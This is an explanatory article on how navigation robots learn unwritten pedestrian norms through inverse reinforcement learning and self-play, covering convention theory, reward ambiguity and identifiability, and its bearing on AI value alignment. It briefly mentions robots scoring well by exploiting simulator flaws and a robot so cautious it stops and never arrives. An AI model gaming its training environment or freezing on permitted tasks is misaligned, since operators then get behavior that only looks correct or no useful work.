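# What robots learning to walk among people show about learning unwritten norms from behavior

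## Unwritten norms, and why walking among people is used to study how machines learn them

Social navigation is the branch of robotics that deals with moving robots among people without collisions and in ways people accept. Food-delivery robots and self-steering wheelchairs need it. People who share a hallway follow rules about how much distance to keep, when to yield and which side to take, but hardly anyone has written these rules down. So for about fifteen years, roboticists have tried to get machines to learn them by watching people. This work also interests AI safety researchers, because the builders of more capable systems face a larger version of the same problem. They have to get a machine to respect what people want and expect of each other, even though nobody can list all of it.

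When two strangers walk toward each other down an office corridor, each has to start moving to one side before knowing what the other will do. They usually pass without speaking. In *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, Moussaïd and colleagues (2009) studied such head-on encounters and found that people slow down markedly when choosing between right and left.

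Several things guide the two walkers. One of them dislikes it when a stranger's sleeve brushes hers. This is a preference, which the other walker may not share and which she would still have if everyone else stopped minding. Both walkers keep right, which is a convention, because keeping left would have worked just as well if both had done it. Further on, the shortest way runs between three people talking, and both walkers go around. Here they follow a norm, a rule that members of a group follow, expect each other to follow, and hold each other to. A convention is a kind of norm that settles a choice between equally good options. Neither walker would knock the other down to save time, even in a building where everybody did so, and this reflects a value, something people care about whatever others do.

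From outside, all four look alike. A camera on the ceiling records two people who kept right, left a gap and took a detour.

### What makes keeping right a convention

The standard account comes from the American philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains in detail. Lewis started from coordination problems, situations in which people can match their actions in more than one way and all gain by matching. In the corridor, two walkers get past each other if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. If one goes right and the other left, they end up face to face. Neither walker cares whether they both keep right or both keep left.

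Under Lewis's definition, a regularity in a group's behavior in a recurring situation is a convention when five conditions hold. Everyone conforms to it. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. If all but one person conform, everyone prefers that the last person does too. Finally, there is another regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer the last person to follow if all the others followed it. These conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

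The fifth condition captures what is arbitrary about a convention, and it is the most important one for a robot. Walkers want to arrive and to avoid collisions, but neither goal favors the right-hand side over the left. A robot that knew both goals perfectly would still have to learn which side people use locally.

Real pedestrians do not fit the definition neatly. Moussaïd and colleagues argue that the preferred side does not follow directly from any asymmetry of the body or from the direction of car traffic, since people in some parts of Great Britain walk on the right while their cars keep left. They suggest a cultural bias, or a convention that organized itself because each person gains by adopting the majority's side, and they propose testing this by observing crowded places without car traffic. *Go left or right?* (2019) reports 32 experiments in which pedestrians, 64 in total, started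 on a circle and walked to the opposite point. Participants differed widely in how often they chose the right, and the overall leaning did not come from a mixture of people who consistently went right and people who consistently went left. On the 5-meter circle, fewer people chose the right as the crowd grew denser. A program that records such people gets frequencies that vary with crowding and from person to person, and somebody has to decide when a frequency counts as a rule.

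There is also a philosophical objection to Lewis that bears on robots. Margaret Gilbert and others hold that conventions concern how people should behave as well as how they do. If there is a convention about how far apart people stand when they talk, someone who stands too close is doing something wrong, but Lewis's five conditions include nothing about right or wrong. Lewis had anticipated this objection. He argued that conventions tend to become norms because each member can see that the others expect and prefer conformity, and because those who don't conform earn reproach or distrust. Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, since one can imagine perfectly rational agents who keep a Lewisian convention going without ever thinking that anybody ought to follow it.

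### What people do and what they think others ought to do

To tell norms from habits, social scientists often use a distinction drawn by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) in *The Rules We Live By*. She defines norms by the expectations of the people who follow them. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do, for example, that enough people in this building keep right. A normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do, for example, that enough people here think I should not walk through their conversation, and that some may show annoyance if I do.

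On Bicchieri's account, a rule is a social norm in a population when a large enough share of people know it and prefer to follow it on two conditions: that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. For some people, the second condition includes the prospect of a sanction. A convention depends only on the expectation that others will follow it. A walker keeps right because others do, and would switch sides if everyone else in the building did. A habit depends on neither expectation. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect others to, but they would keep their coats on even if others took theirs off. Moral rules are unconditional in a different way, at least in principle, because other people's killing would be no good reason to join in. She concedes in a footnote that these commitments have collapsed under extreme conditions, such as those in concentration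 camps.

Bicchieri's distinctions all depend on what people would do if their beliefs about others changed, and watching them in ordinary circumstances does not show this. Some norms also produce almost no visible behavior. When people do not stare at passers-by, an observer cannot tell whether they are following a rule or are just not interested without finding out what they believe. Bicchieri's most striking example comes from Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers. Some of them mended their roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help that they would then have to repay. The norm of returning favors shaped what they did, but a camera would have recorded only people mending roofs at night.

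Engineers have tended to distinguish less strictly between kinds of norms. *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning* (Johnson and Kuipers, 2018) describes a robotic wheelchair, built at the University of Michigan, that learns from the people it passes. Johnson and Kuipers place driving on the right on the same spectrum as moral principles about lying and stealing, and they treat all the norms on it as society's way of steering its members away from selfish choices. Their model case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

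Bicchieri would distinguish keeping right from not cutting through a conversation. Keeping right is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a walker who breaks the rule mostly just gets in people's way, including her own. Cutting through a conversation is closer to one, since the walker saves a few steps by disturbing the people talking. If Bicchieri is right, a robot that learns which side to walk on has learned the easy kind of rule, which helps it reach its destination once it knows what others do. The harder kind requires it to give something up. The line between the two can shift, as she points out. When breaking a convention harms other people, as reckless driving does, they start to blame whoever breaks it, and the convention becomes a full social norm. Rules about personal distance have changed in the same way.

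### Learning from behavior

In robotics, a policy is the rule a machine uses to choose an action in each situation, such as how much to turn and how fast to go given the people nearby and their distances. A demonstration is a recorded example of behavior for the machine to learn from, such as the track of a pedestrian crossing a lobby or the log of a robot that a person steered by remote control.

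A reward function is a formula that scores behavior, with higher scores for better behavior. Designers usually build it from features, which are measured properties such as travel time or the distance to the nearest person, and give each feature a weight. A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed. In reinforcement learning, the machine trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible by trying actions and becoming more likely to repeat those that score well. For crowds, this mostly happens in simulation because the early trials are full of collisions. The method needs no demonstrations, but someone has to write the reward function, and anything that person forgets to score won't affect the reward.

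In imitation learning, the machine trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions without trying to infer the reasons for them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behavior, then uses that function to plan its own actions.

Suppose the people in the recordings always walk a meter from the right-hand wall because the office doors along it open outward. A robot that imitates them will keep the same distance in a corridor without doors. Inverse reinforcement learning might do better and recover the aversion to doors, provided the designers included distance to doors among the features. Otherwise, it has to explain the gap using other features and may infer a false preference, such as a liking for the middle of corridors. The robot's behavior would then look normal in the original building but odd in one without those doors.

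Both kinds of learning also assume that the demonstrations are good. In *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, Karnan (2024) states that alignment through demonstrations depends on the demonstrators having behaved as people want a robot to behave. Karnan also discusses learning from people who score what the robot does, step in when it goes wrong, or rank examples of its behavior from better to worse.

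### Why researchers chose corridors and crowds

Johnson and Kuipers warn that robots unconstrained by social norms could do unintended harm even while pursuing goals that people gave them. They cite *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence. They conclude that researchers must study how machines can learn norms from experience, and they set two requirements for the behavior studied. It should be physical and take place in the real world, unlike the artificial games used in much earlier work. Each interaction should also last seconds to minutes, because an experimenter cannot collect many examples of a norm that takes weeks to play out. A wheelchair moving around a campus meets both requirements because it passes one person after another, and each pass is a complete social encounter.

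Corridors also lack the official rules that make driving easier to study. In *ACME*, a collection of recordings from five countries, Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast service robots with self-driving cars, which have lane markings, traffic lights and right-of-way laws to guide them. A robot in a hallway has no such guides and must work out from context how close is too close, which side to stay on and how to yield in a tight space. This makes the robot maker's job harder, but it helps researchers test whether machines can learn unwritten rules, because the robot cannot fall back on a written version.

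Mistakes do comparatively little harm. A wheelchair that passes someone on the wrong side at walking pace causes a moment's awkwardness, and in the Michigan experiments a researcher operated the machine throughout and could take over if a situation became unsafe. But Karnan points to the danger of accidents with children, elderly people and people who cannot see well, and notes that safety concerns have led to bans on robots on roads and sidewalks.

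Data are also plentiful, because anyone who walks past a sensor supplies an example, without training and often without noticing. Marpally and colleagues observe that recordings of people are much richer and more numerous than recordings of robots. But recordings of people are somewhat less relevant to robots, because people may treat a robot differently from a fellow pedestrian. For that reason, Marpally and colleagues put great effort into recording robots among crowds.

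The connection to AI alignment is the theme of Karnan's whole dissertation. He uses "value misalignment" to mean learned robot behavior that doesn't match people's intentions and preferences, and illustrates it with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold also applied to his food and drink. A robot asked only to reach a destination without hitting anything may roll over a flower bed, cut through a group of people, or become so cautious that it stops and never gets there. The first two behaviors do what the instructions required, and the third at least breaks none of them.

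Karnan uses the word "value" narrowly, however. He treats "alignment in behavior" as another name for value alignment, so he tests behavior. For a robot that imitates a person's route, he measures how far its path strays from the person's. For robots that choose between grass and pavement, he checks whether they respect the operator's ranking of the terrains, and for robots among people, he asks human participants how safe and socially acceptable the behavior seemed. These are sensible tests of behavior in the places where he ran them, but they don't show whether the robot would still do the right thing where the reasons behind the behavior called for something else. Bicchieri's coat wearers and the Ik illustrate that gap. It is most of the problem for people who work on value learning, which tries to have an AI system infer what people care about and act on it.

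Six difficulties recur in the work on crowds. A machine that infers what a pedestrian wants can find several motives that explain the same walk equally well. Even if it knew what everyone wanted, it could not tell from that alone on which side they would pass each other. A regularity in the data may be a norm or a habit that nobody would defend. A robot that trains among simulated people can score well by exploiting flaws in the simulation that are absent in real people. The people who teach a robot and the people who judge it disagree about what good behavior is. Following a rule that is correct in one country can be rude in another.

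Most of the robotics papers that document these difficulties do not discuss advanced AI, and Johnson and Kuipers give it a single sentence. Each difficulty needs its own argument about whether a wheelchair in a hallway has much in common with a language model, or with the kind of AI that the researcher Rohin Shah has in mind when he proposes that machines learn to follow human norms.

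## A wheelchair that infers what pedestrians want from how they walk

One walk can fit several motives, as a robotic wheelchair at the University of Freiburg in Germany illustrates. *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation* (Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2012) described an early version of the wheelchair's method, and *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) developed it in full. The researchers recorded people walking around each other, inferred a cost function that would explain how they walked, and had the wheelchair use it to plan its own path.

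A conventional planner treats pedestrians as obstacles. If two people walk side by side toward the wheelchair and fill the hallway, the planner finds no free path and stops. A person in the same spot would keep going and expect the pair to make room. But the pair's movements and the wheelchair's best path depend on each other, so Kretzschmar and colleagues plan for everyone at once. Their program searches over joint trajectories, each containing one path for every person in the encounter and one for the wheelchair. It picks the joint trajectory that is most likely under a model of how people walk, then steers the wheelchair along the wheelchair's path in it. The program replans up to five times a second, so it can adjust when a pedestrian departs from the predicted path.

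### Five features and a weight for each

The model scores a joint trajectory on five features, which Kretzschmar and colleagues chose by hand after reading earlier research on pedestrians:

- travel time, summed over everyone in the encounter
- squared acceleration, added up along each path, because people avoid speeding up and slowing down for nothing
- squared speed, because walking faster than usual is uncomfortable
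- closeness to other people, measured as one divided by the squared distance and added up over time, so that a second spent half a meter from somebody counts four times as much as a second spent a meter away
- closeness to the nearest wall or other fixed obstacle, measured in the same way

The cost of a joint trajectory x is the weighted sum of its features, θ·f(x) = θ₁f₁(x) + … + θ₅f₅(x). The program learns only the weights, which can naturally be read as motives. For example, a large weight on closeness to others describes people who will take a detour to avoid being near anyone.

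To find the weights, the program averages each feature over all the recorded trajectories. It then looks for a probability distribution over trajectories whose averages are the same. This is called feature matching. Many different distributions usually have the right averages, so Kretzschmar and colleagues follow a 2008 proposal by Brian Ziebart and colleagues and take the one with the highest entropy. Entropy, −∑ p(x) log p(x), measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The idea is that the most even distribution adds nothing to the averages that the observer actually has. Maximizing entropy under the condition that the averages match always leads to the same form:

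p(x) = exp(−θ·f(x)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In this formula, each extra unit of cost divides the probability of a path by about 2.7. Under this model, people mostly take low-cost paths and sometimes take high-cost ones, which suits pedestrians because their paths vary from one walk to the next.

Because no formula gives the weights directly, the program starts with a guess, draws sample trajectories from the model and compares their average features with the recorded ones. If the simulated walkers keep closer together than the real ones did, the program raises the weight on closeness. It repeats this until the averages agree. The resulting weights also make the recordings as probable as a model of this form can.

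The five features, however, do not distinguish passing on the left from passing on the right. If two people meet head-on in an empty corridor, the mirror image of their encounter takes the same time, needs the same speeds and leaves the same gaps, so it has the same cost whatever the weights are. Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore add a separate distribution over the ways in which people can pass each other and the obstacles around them. Two joint trajectories count as the same way of passing if one can be bent into the other without a collision. The second distribution has the same exponential form but uses different features. One is the angle through which the line between two walkers turns as they pass, which is positive if they pass on the right and negative if they pass on the left. Another counts how often somebody walks through a group, and a third is the cost of the most likely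 trajectory for each way of passing. The designers had to supply the turning angle as a feature because the side on which people pass is a convention, and its weight lets the model learn the local preference.

### How well the method imitated people

Kretzschmar and colleagues learned their model's weights from two sets of recordings. They made the first set themselves, using a motion-capture system to record four people walking around an area of about 11 by 8 meters for an hour. To distract the participants from their walking, the experimenters had them read and memorize newspaper articles at numbered spots. At a signal, all four walked to their next spots at the same time and had to get around each other, which produced 81 joint trajectories. The second set covers 12 minutes at a hotel entrance and contains 71 joint trajectories of three to five pedestrians each.

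The researchers repeatedly set aside a fifth of the encounters, trained on the rest, and predicted the paths in the fifth they had set aside. The method predicted them more accurately than the 2012 version and two other established methods. One was the social forces model, in which simulated walkers repel each other like particles and are pulled toward their destinations. The other was a collision-avoidance rule called reciprocal velocity obstacles. The researchers gave all four methods the walkers' true destinations. Since the results appear separately for each place, the test encounters seem to have come from the same rooms as the training data, which makes this a fairly mild test of whether the weights carry over.

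Another test measured whether the paths looked human. Ten judges each watched 40 animated runs, drawn equally from the real recordings, the new method, the 2012 version and the social forces model. They took 79% of the real runs for human behavior, compared with 68% of the new method's, 40% of the 2012 version's and 35% of the social forces model's. The new method's advantage over the other two models was statistically significant, but with roughly 100 judgments per source, the gap between it and the real runs is harder to interpret.

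The 68% result is good evidence that the method imitates people well in these rooms, but very weak evidence about what people want. The judges saw only paths, so any other weights that produced the same paths would have received the same score.

The wheelchair drove through an office corridor with an obstacle in the middle. In one trial, the program predicted that an oncoming pedestrian would pass the obstacle on one side, but he insisted on the other, and the wheelchair gave way. In simulation, Kretzschmar and colleagues compared their method with A*, a standard path-search algorithm, in ten scenarios. The A* planner assumed that pedestrians would keep their speed and direction. When it had to plan to stay 0.8 meters from people, it stopped the robot in 60% of the time steps. With 0.2 meters, it rarely stopped but came within 0.16 meters of people. The learned method never had to stop and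 kept at least 0.34 meters away on average. But the two simulated pedestrians replayed the recorded movements of real people stepping aside for a third person. They made room whatever the robot did, which favors a method that counts on others to make room.

### Two routes to the exit

Reading the weights as motives is problematic because of reward ambiguity: many different reward functions explain the same behavior equally well.

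People leaving an office can take one of two routes to the exit. The short route takes 10 seconds and leads past a group of people, so its closeness score is 2. The detour takes 12 seconds and has a closeness score of 1. An observer counts several thousand people and finds that 73% take the detour. If θt is the weight on time and θc the weight on closeness, the short route costs 10θt + 2θc and the detour costs 12θt + θc. According to the maximum-entropy formula, the odds in favor of the detour are exp(θc − 2θt). The observed odds, 73 to 27, are about 2.7, or exp(1). The observer has therefore learned that

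θc − 2θt = 1

and nothing else. One equation cannot fix two weights. People with θt = 0 and θc = 1 don't mind how long they walk and mildly dislike being close to strangers. People with θt = 1 and θc = 3 are in a hurry and dislike closeness a lot. Both kinds take the detour 73% of the time, and counting another million people would not tell them apart.

Now suppose that building work lengthens the detour to 14 seconds. The odds in favor of the detour become exp(θc − 4θt), and the two explanations come apart:

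| Weights | Share taking the 12-second detour | Share taking the 14-second detour |
|---|---|---|
| θt = 0, θc = 1 | 73% | 73% |
| θt = 1, θc = 3 | 73% | 27% |

Before the building work, a robot with the wrong weights would have fitted in perfectly, but afterward it would usually choose the unpopular route.

Maximum entropy selects a distribution over paths, but it can leave the weights undetermined. Roboticists sometimes write as if it settled the weights too. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024), for example, credits the principle with ensuring a unique cost function. Suppose there is a third, middle route that takes 11 seconds and has a closeness score of 1.5, and the observer has recorded only the averages, 11.46 seconds and 1.27. Those averages would result if 73% of people took the detour and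 27% took the short route, or if 46% took the detour and 54% took the middle route. Maximum entropy instead predicts 59% on the detour, 28% on the middle route and 13% on the short route. But any weights that satisfy θc − 2θt ≈ 1.5 now produce this distribution. Setting θt to 0 and θc to 1.5 fits as well as setting them to 1 and 3.5, so the observer still can't tell whether these people are in a hurry.

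Chandra and colleagues have a point. The problem in the example arises because every route that reduces closeness by one unit takes exactly two more seconds. If the available paths vary in more ways, as they surely did in the Freiburg recordings, where people could bend their paths and change speed freely, only one set of weights fits. Even then, the weights are unique only for the features the designers listed and for an assumed level of randomness. That level has to be assumed because someone who cares twice as much about everything but chooses twice as erratically would leave the same record.

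### How much of the reward stays open

In 1964, before this line of robotics began, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover a controller's cost function by watching it act optimally. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its first well-known algorithms. It described the full set of reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal and called the size of that set, its "degeneracy," a key issue. The set includes trivial reward functions, such as one that gives every action the same reward and so makes every policy optimal. A pedestrian's careful path around people who are talking is therefore consistent with her having no preference about where she walks.

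The assumption that costlier actions are rarer rules out this extreme case, because somebody who cared about nothing would then wander around at random. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much remains open under that assumption. Their setting divides the world into states, such as squares on a floor plan, with a few possible actions in each. A discount factor γ, a number below one, says how much less a reward is worth for each step that it lies in the future. The observer knows the policy perfectly, meaning the probability π(a|s) that the walker takes action a in state s. The observer also knows how likely each action is to lead to each next state s′. Even so, Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

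f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

produces exactly the observed policy. Here λ is the degree of randomness in the walker's choices and E is the average over possible next states. Under this reward function, v(s) is the value of being in state s, with everything that will follow taken into account. The observed behavior puts no limits on v.

A walker's policy, the probability that she takes each action in each place, does not fully determine her reward function. On a floor plan with 100 squares and five possible actions in each, the reward function consists of 500 numbers. The policy supplies only four independent numbers per square, since the five probabilities must add up to one. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each square. Cao and colleagues describe the basic difficulty as separating the immediate reward of a step from what the walker expects it to lead to. They add that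 many maximum-entropy methods tacitly resolve this by assuming that she considers only the immediate reward. That assumption fits pedestrians poorly, since they start moving aside well before they meet.

Part of this freedom is harmless. Reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Suppose Φ is 5 for a doorway and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. Stepping into the doorway then earns 4.5 extra points. Stepping out on the next step loses 5 points, or 4.5 after discounting, so the bonus and penalty cancel out. A pedestrian with the shaped reward seems to value doorways but walks exactly like one without it, in this building and in any other.

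The reward for an action becomes harmful when it includes the action's usual consequences. In a building where strangers generally make way, a reward for heading straight at them may fit the recorded behavior very well, because it already counts the clear path that usually follows. A robot using the same reward where strangers stand their ground would drive up to them and get stuck. Cao and colleagues compare this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. Patterns in people's decisions change when the rules change, so a forecaster who knows only the patterns, and not the reasons for them, will be wrong about new rules.

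*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether ambiguity is harmful. Ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well give the same answer for the intended use. In the office with two routes, the ambiguity between the two sets of weights is harmless if the robot only has to predict traffic in the corridor as it was, but harmful if the robot must also cope with the building work. More data of the same kind cannot change this, since the paper's results already assume an infinite amount. Skalse and colleagues find such limits both for demonstrations and for people's comparisons of trajectories.

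Data from a changed environment can help. If the observer returns to the office after the building work and finds 27% on the detour, then θc − 4θt = −1. Together with the old equation, this gives θt = 1 and θc = 3. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if somebody acts on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, an observer can recover the reward except for a constant added everywhere. A second office with routes of 20 and 24 seconds and closeness scores of 4 and 2 would not be different enough, because it would produce the old equation multiplied by two. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, for two environments with n states each, the reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when the matrix of a particular system of linear equations has rank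 2n − 1.

People walk through all sorts of buildings, so robot makers can record them in many environments, but the theorems assume that the reward stays the same across them. A robot maker who combines recordings from a lab and a hotel entrance is watching different people, some on a break and some late for a train, and has to assume that they all weigh time and closeness alike. That assumption is even less plausible when people disagree about how to behave, which a later section covers.

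### The motives that a robot can find

All of this assumes that the list of features is complete. If the list leaves out something people care about, the other weights absorb its effect, as with the office doors that open outward. Suppose the short route to the exit also leads through a puddle, and the people in the building give time a weight of 1, closeness a weight of 0, and the puddle a penalty of 3. The short route then has a total penalty of 13 and the detour 12, so once again 73% take the detour. An observer who correctly assumes θt = 1 but has no feature for puddles will conclude that θc = 3. When the floor dries, only 12% of people will still take the detour, but the robot will keep predicting 73% and will go around people who would not have minded it passing close.

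Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, noted that researchers usually chose features without systematically comparing the alternatives. They built software for such comparisons and tested two learning methods with several feature sets in large simulations. Kim and Pineau (2015), in *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built another robotic wheelchair at McGill University, which learned from a person steering it with a joystick. Its features were the crowd's density, speed and velocity (speed together with direction), and the distance to the goal. In the same hallway, this wheelchair and the Freiburg one would infer different motives for the same pedestrians simply because their designers chose different features.

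Kim and Pineau also use a technique that removes unnecessary features by pushing their weights to zero. This makes the result simpler but not necessarily more accurate. With the two routes to the exit, we could drop time and explain the counts by a dislike of closeness, or drop closeness and explain them just as well by setting θt to −0.5, which would mean that people enjoy a longer walk.

Kim and Pineau expect their cost function to work in other places with similar pedestrian traffic, because it depends on how people move and not on the map. As evidence of this transfer, they report that their wheelchair's paths were closer to a human driver's than a standard planner's were, even under conditions that differed from the training data. They count a path as socially adaptive if it resembles one that a person would plan in similar conditions, so their evidence, like that from Freiburg, is about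 how closely the robot's paths resemble human ones.

One response is to let a neural network find the features. Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings of pedestrians on a university campus and a sidewalk to train a network that computes the reward. The network could combine its inputs in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. But the designers still chose the inputs, which encoded collision risk from nearby people and the direction of the goal.

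In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to assign a reward to each square of the floor. Its inputs are a picture of the scene from above, the past paths of a robot and a person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. The robot had to get through a narrow doorway in a simulated building while a person came the other way and did not back off. The network learned from 15 demonstrations by people steering the robot. In 13 new situations, with five runs each, the robot succeeded about 92% of the time. Without a step that smooths the reward map, it succeeded about 82% of the time, roughly the same as a hand-written rule that told a stuck robot to go back to its starting point and wait. A robot that used only ORCA, a collision-avoidance rule in which each of two agents takes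 half the effort of avoiding the other, got stuck in 10 of the 13 situations.

Kathuria and colleagues say that learning from images "removes any design biases" introduced by handmade features. Designers no longer need to think of puddles in advance, at least if the puddles are visible from above. But a short list of features keeps the number of possible explanations small. The Freiburg model has five weights to fit for its continuous features, while a reward map of 60 by 60 squares has 3,600 entries, and 15 demonstrations leave most of the squares unvisited. A great many maps must fit the data equally well. The smoothing step chooses among them by preferring maps in which neighboring squares have similar rewards. That is a sensible engineering choice, and it helped, but neither smoothing nor maximum entropy is based on anyone's motives. Kathuria and colleagues also concede that the quality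 of a demonstration is hard to quantify.

### Discomfort or expectation

Crowds add another ambiguity, because a pedestrian's path also depends on how she expects other people to move. Suppose a woman keeps well away from a man holding a phone. She may dislike being close to strangers, or she may not mind closeness but expect him to swerve into her path without looking. Her path would be the same either way. A robot that meets her should leave plenty of room if she dislikes closeness, but if she was only worried about swerving, it could pass quite close, provided it moved predictably.

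The theorems above do not cover this case, because they assume that the observer knows what each action is likely to lead to. When the walker is alone, the observer can work that out from the floor plan. In a crowd, the result of an action depends on how other people react, and the walker chooses based on how she believes they will react. Recordings show how people reacted on average, which may differ from what she expected. If the observer knows neither her reward nor her beliefs, strong discomfort with mild worries may fit her behavior as well as mild discomfort with strong worries. A similar difficulty comes up later with language models, where an observer who does not know how people fall short of rationality cannot infer what they want from their choices.

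The Freiburg model handles the problem by assuming that people cooperate, each behaving in a way that lets everyone reach their destination as comfortably as possible. It combines everyone's travel time and closeness to others into a single cost. The agents have no separate expectations of one another, so they can't have mistaken ones. Kretzschmar and colleagues say that the assumption of cooperation would fail in an evacuation, where each person looks after herself, but argue from their experiments that it is reasonable in an office. It probably is, if the aim is to get a wheelchair down a hallway. But with a shared cost, the model can't distinguish whether someone stepped aside for her own comfort, for the other person's, or because she thought he would be annoyed if she didn't. On Bicchieri's account, a social norm depends on expectations of that last kind.

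Chandra and colleagues give up the shared cost. In their model, each pedestrian has her own weights for distance to the goal, distance to others and effort, so that one person can be timid and another in a hurry. A program that solves games computes how each person would act given how the others act. This can capture differences that the Freiburg model averages away, and the predictions do improve. At a busy campus intersection, the average distance between predicted and real positions was 0.26 meters, against 0.40 for a version with one set of weights for everybody. (The paper's abstract claims a more than twofold improvement on these recordings, which its own table does not bear out.)

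But separate weights add unknowns, and the method still has to assume something about what people expect of each other. The game solver assumes that everyone correctly predicts what the others will do, so it can't represent the woman who is wrong about the man with the phone. Even a method that allowed for such mistakes might not find them in the intersection data. Chandra and colleagues kept 20 recorded walks, five in each of four directions, and combined them into 500 examples with three walkers each. Most of these groups can never have met, so their paths may show a lot about where people were going and how fast, but little about how they responded to each other.

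## Simulated walkers that invent their own passing rule

With the Freiburg wheelchair, several sets of motives fitted the same recorded walks. One set of motives can also fit several ways of walking. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Chen, Everett and colleagues trained simulated walkers to reach their destinations quickly without colliding (*Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). They used no recordings of people and gave the walkers no rule about which side to pass on, but the walkers began to pass each other on a consistent side.

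Chen and colleagues avoided using recordings because measurements such as the distance people keep vary from person to person, and even between two walks by the same person. They therefore doubted that a robot that matched the averages from one place would behave well in another.

### Training against a copy

Each simulated walker, or agent, can observe the other's position, velocity and size, but not its destination or preferred speed. It receives a reward for arriving and a penalty for colliding or coming too close. In a later version of the system, described in *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2019), the reward for arriving is 1, the penalty for a collision is 0.25, and the penalty for coming within 0.2 meters of another agent is up to 0.1. Later rewards are discounted, so an agent gains more by arriving sooner.

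To choose well, an agent also needs some idea of what the other one will do. Chen and colleagues used self-play, which means that the other agent is a copy of the learner and follows the same policy. As the learner improves, so does its partner, and nobody has to write a model of a pedestrian. (Other researchers train robots among simulated pedestrians that follow a fixed rule, which causes a different kind of trouble, covered in a later section.)

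When two identical agents had to swap places, each moved to its right. They still did this when the researchers shifted the starting positions slightly. With a larger shift, they switched sides because the other side had become the shorter path.

This looks like the rule that people follow in North America, but two agents of different sizes and speeds passed each other on the left. People who keep right do so regardless of the other walker's size or speed. The agents' policy uses position, velocity, size and destination together, so Chen and colleagues thought a tie-breaking habit learned this way was unlikely to depend on position alone. They also could not control which habits emerged, because these depended largely on the network's starting values and the random encounters used in training. They trained another network with up to four agents and no passing rule, and it mostly used the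 right side both to pass oncoming agents and to overtake slower ones. People who keep right usually overtake on the left, so the network matched neither the right-handed convention nor the left-handed one.

Simulated drivers develop rules in a similar way. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020), agents trained only to reach their destinations quickly without colliding began to follow lanes and use traffic lights. The most important factors were noise in the agents' perception and the density of traffic.

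Chen and colleagues conjecture that human norms for walking also emerge from people avoiding each other efficiently, each counting on the other's cooperation. Their simulations make this a plausible explanation of why a group has a passing rule, but it can't explain why the group has that particular rule, since the same pressures produced right-hand passing for some pairs and left-hand passing for others. The simulated agents also have nothing like Bicchieri's normative expectations, so an agent that broke the pattern might lose time or collide, but the others wouldn't think it rude.

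### Two equally good answers

Modeling the corridor encounter as a small game shows why self-play leaves the passing side to chance. Each walker keeps to its own left or right, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't.

| | Other walker moves right | Other walker moves left |
|---|---|---|
| Robot moves right | 1 | 0 |
| Robot moves left | 0 | 1 |

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Both walkers moving right is one equilibrium and both moving left is another, with the same reward. In a third, each walker chooses a side by flipping a coin, which gives an average reward of only 0.5. This equilibrium is unstable, because once either side becomes slightly more common, a walker does better by always choosing that side. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) defines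 a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game.

Suppose a half-trained policy happens to move right 52% of the time. Its partner is a copy, so moving right succeeds 52% of the time and moving left 48%. Training makes the more successful move more frequent, which makes it more successful still, until the policy always moves right. If the policy had started at 48%, it would have ended up always moving left. In both cases it earns a perfect score against its copy, so the score doesn't show whether people in the building use the same side.

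In a building where 90% of people keep right, the policy that learned to move right succeeds 90% of the time, and the one that learned to move left succeeds 10% of the time. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a similar example with two robots from separate training runs. Each has learned to swerve left or right at random, so they crash half the time when they meet. Self-play has no such problem in chess or Go, because all optimal strategies are interchangeable when one player's gain is the other's loss.

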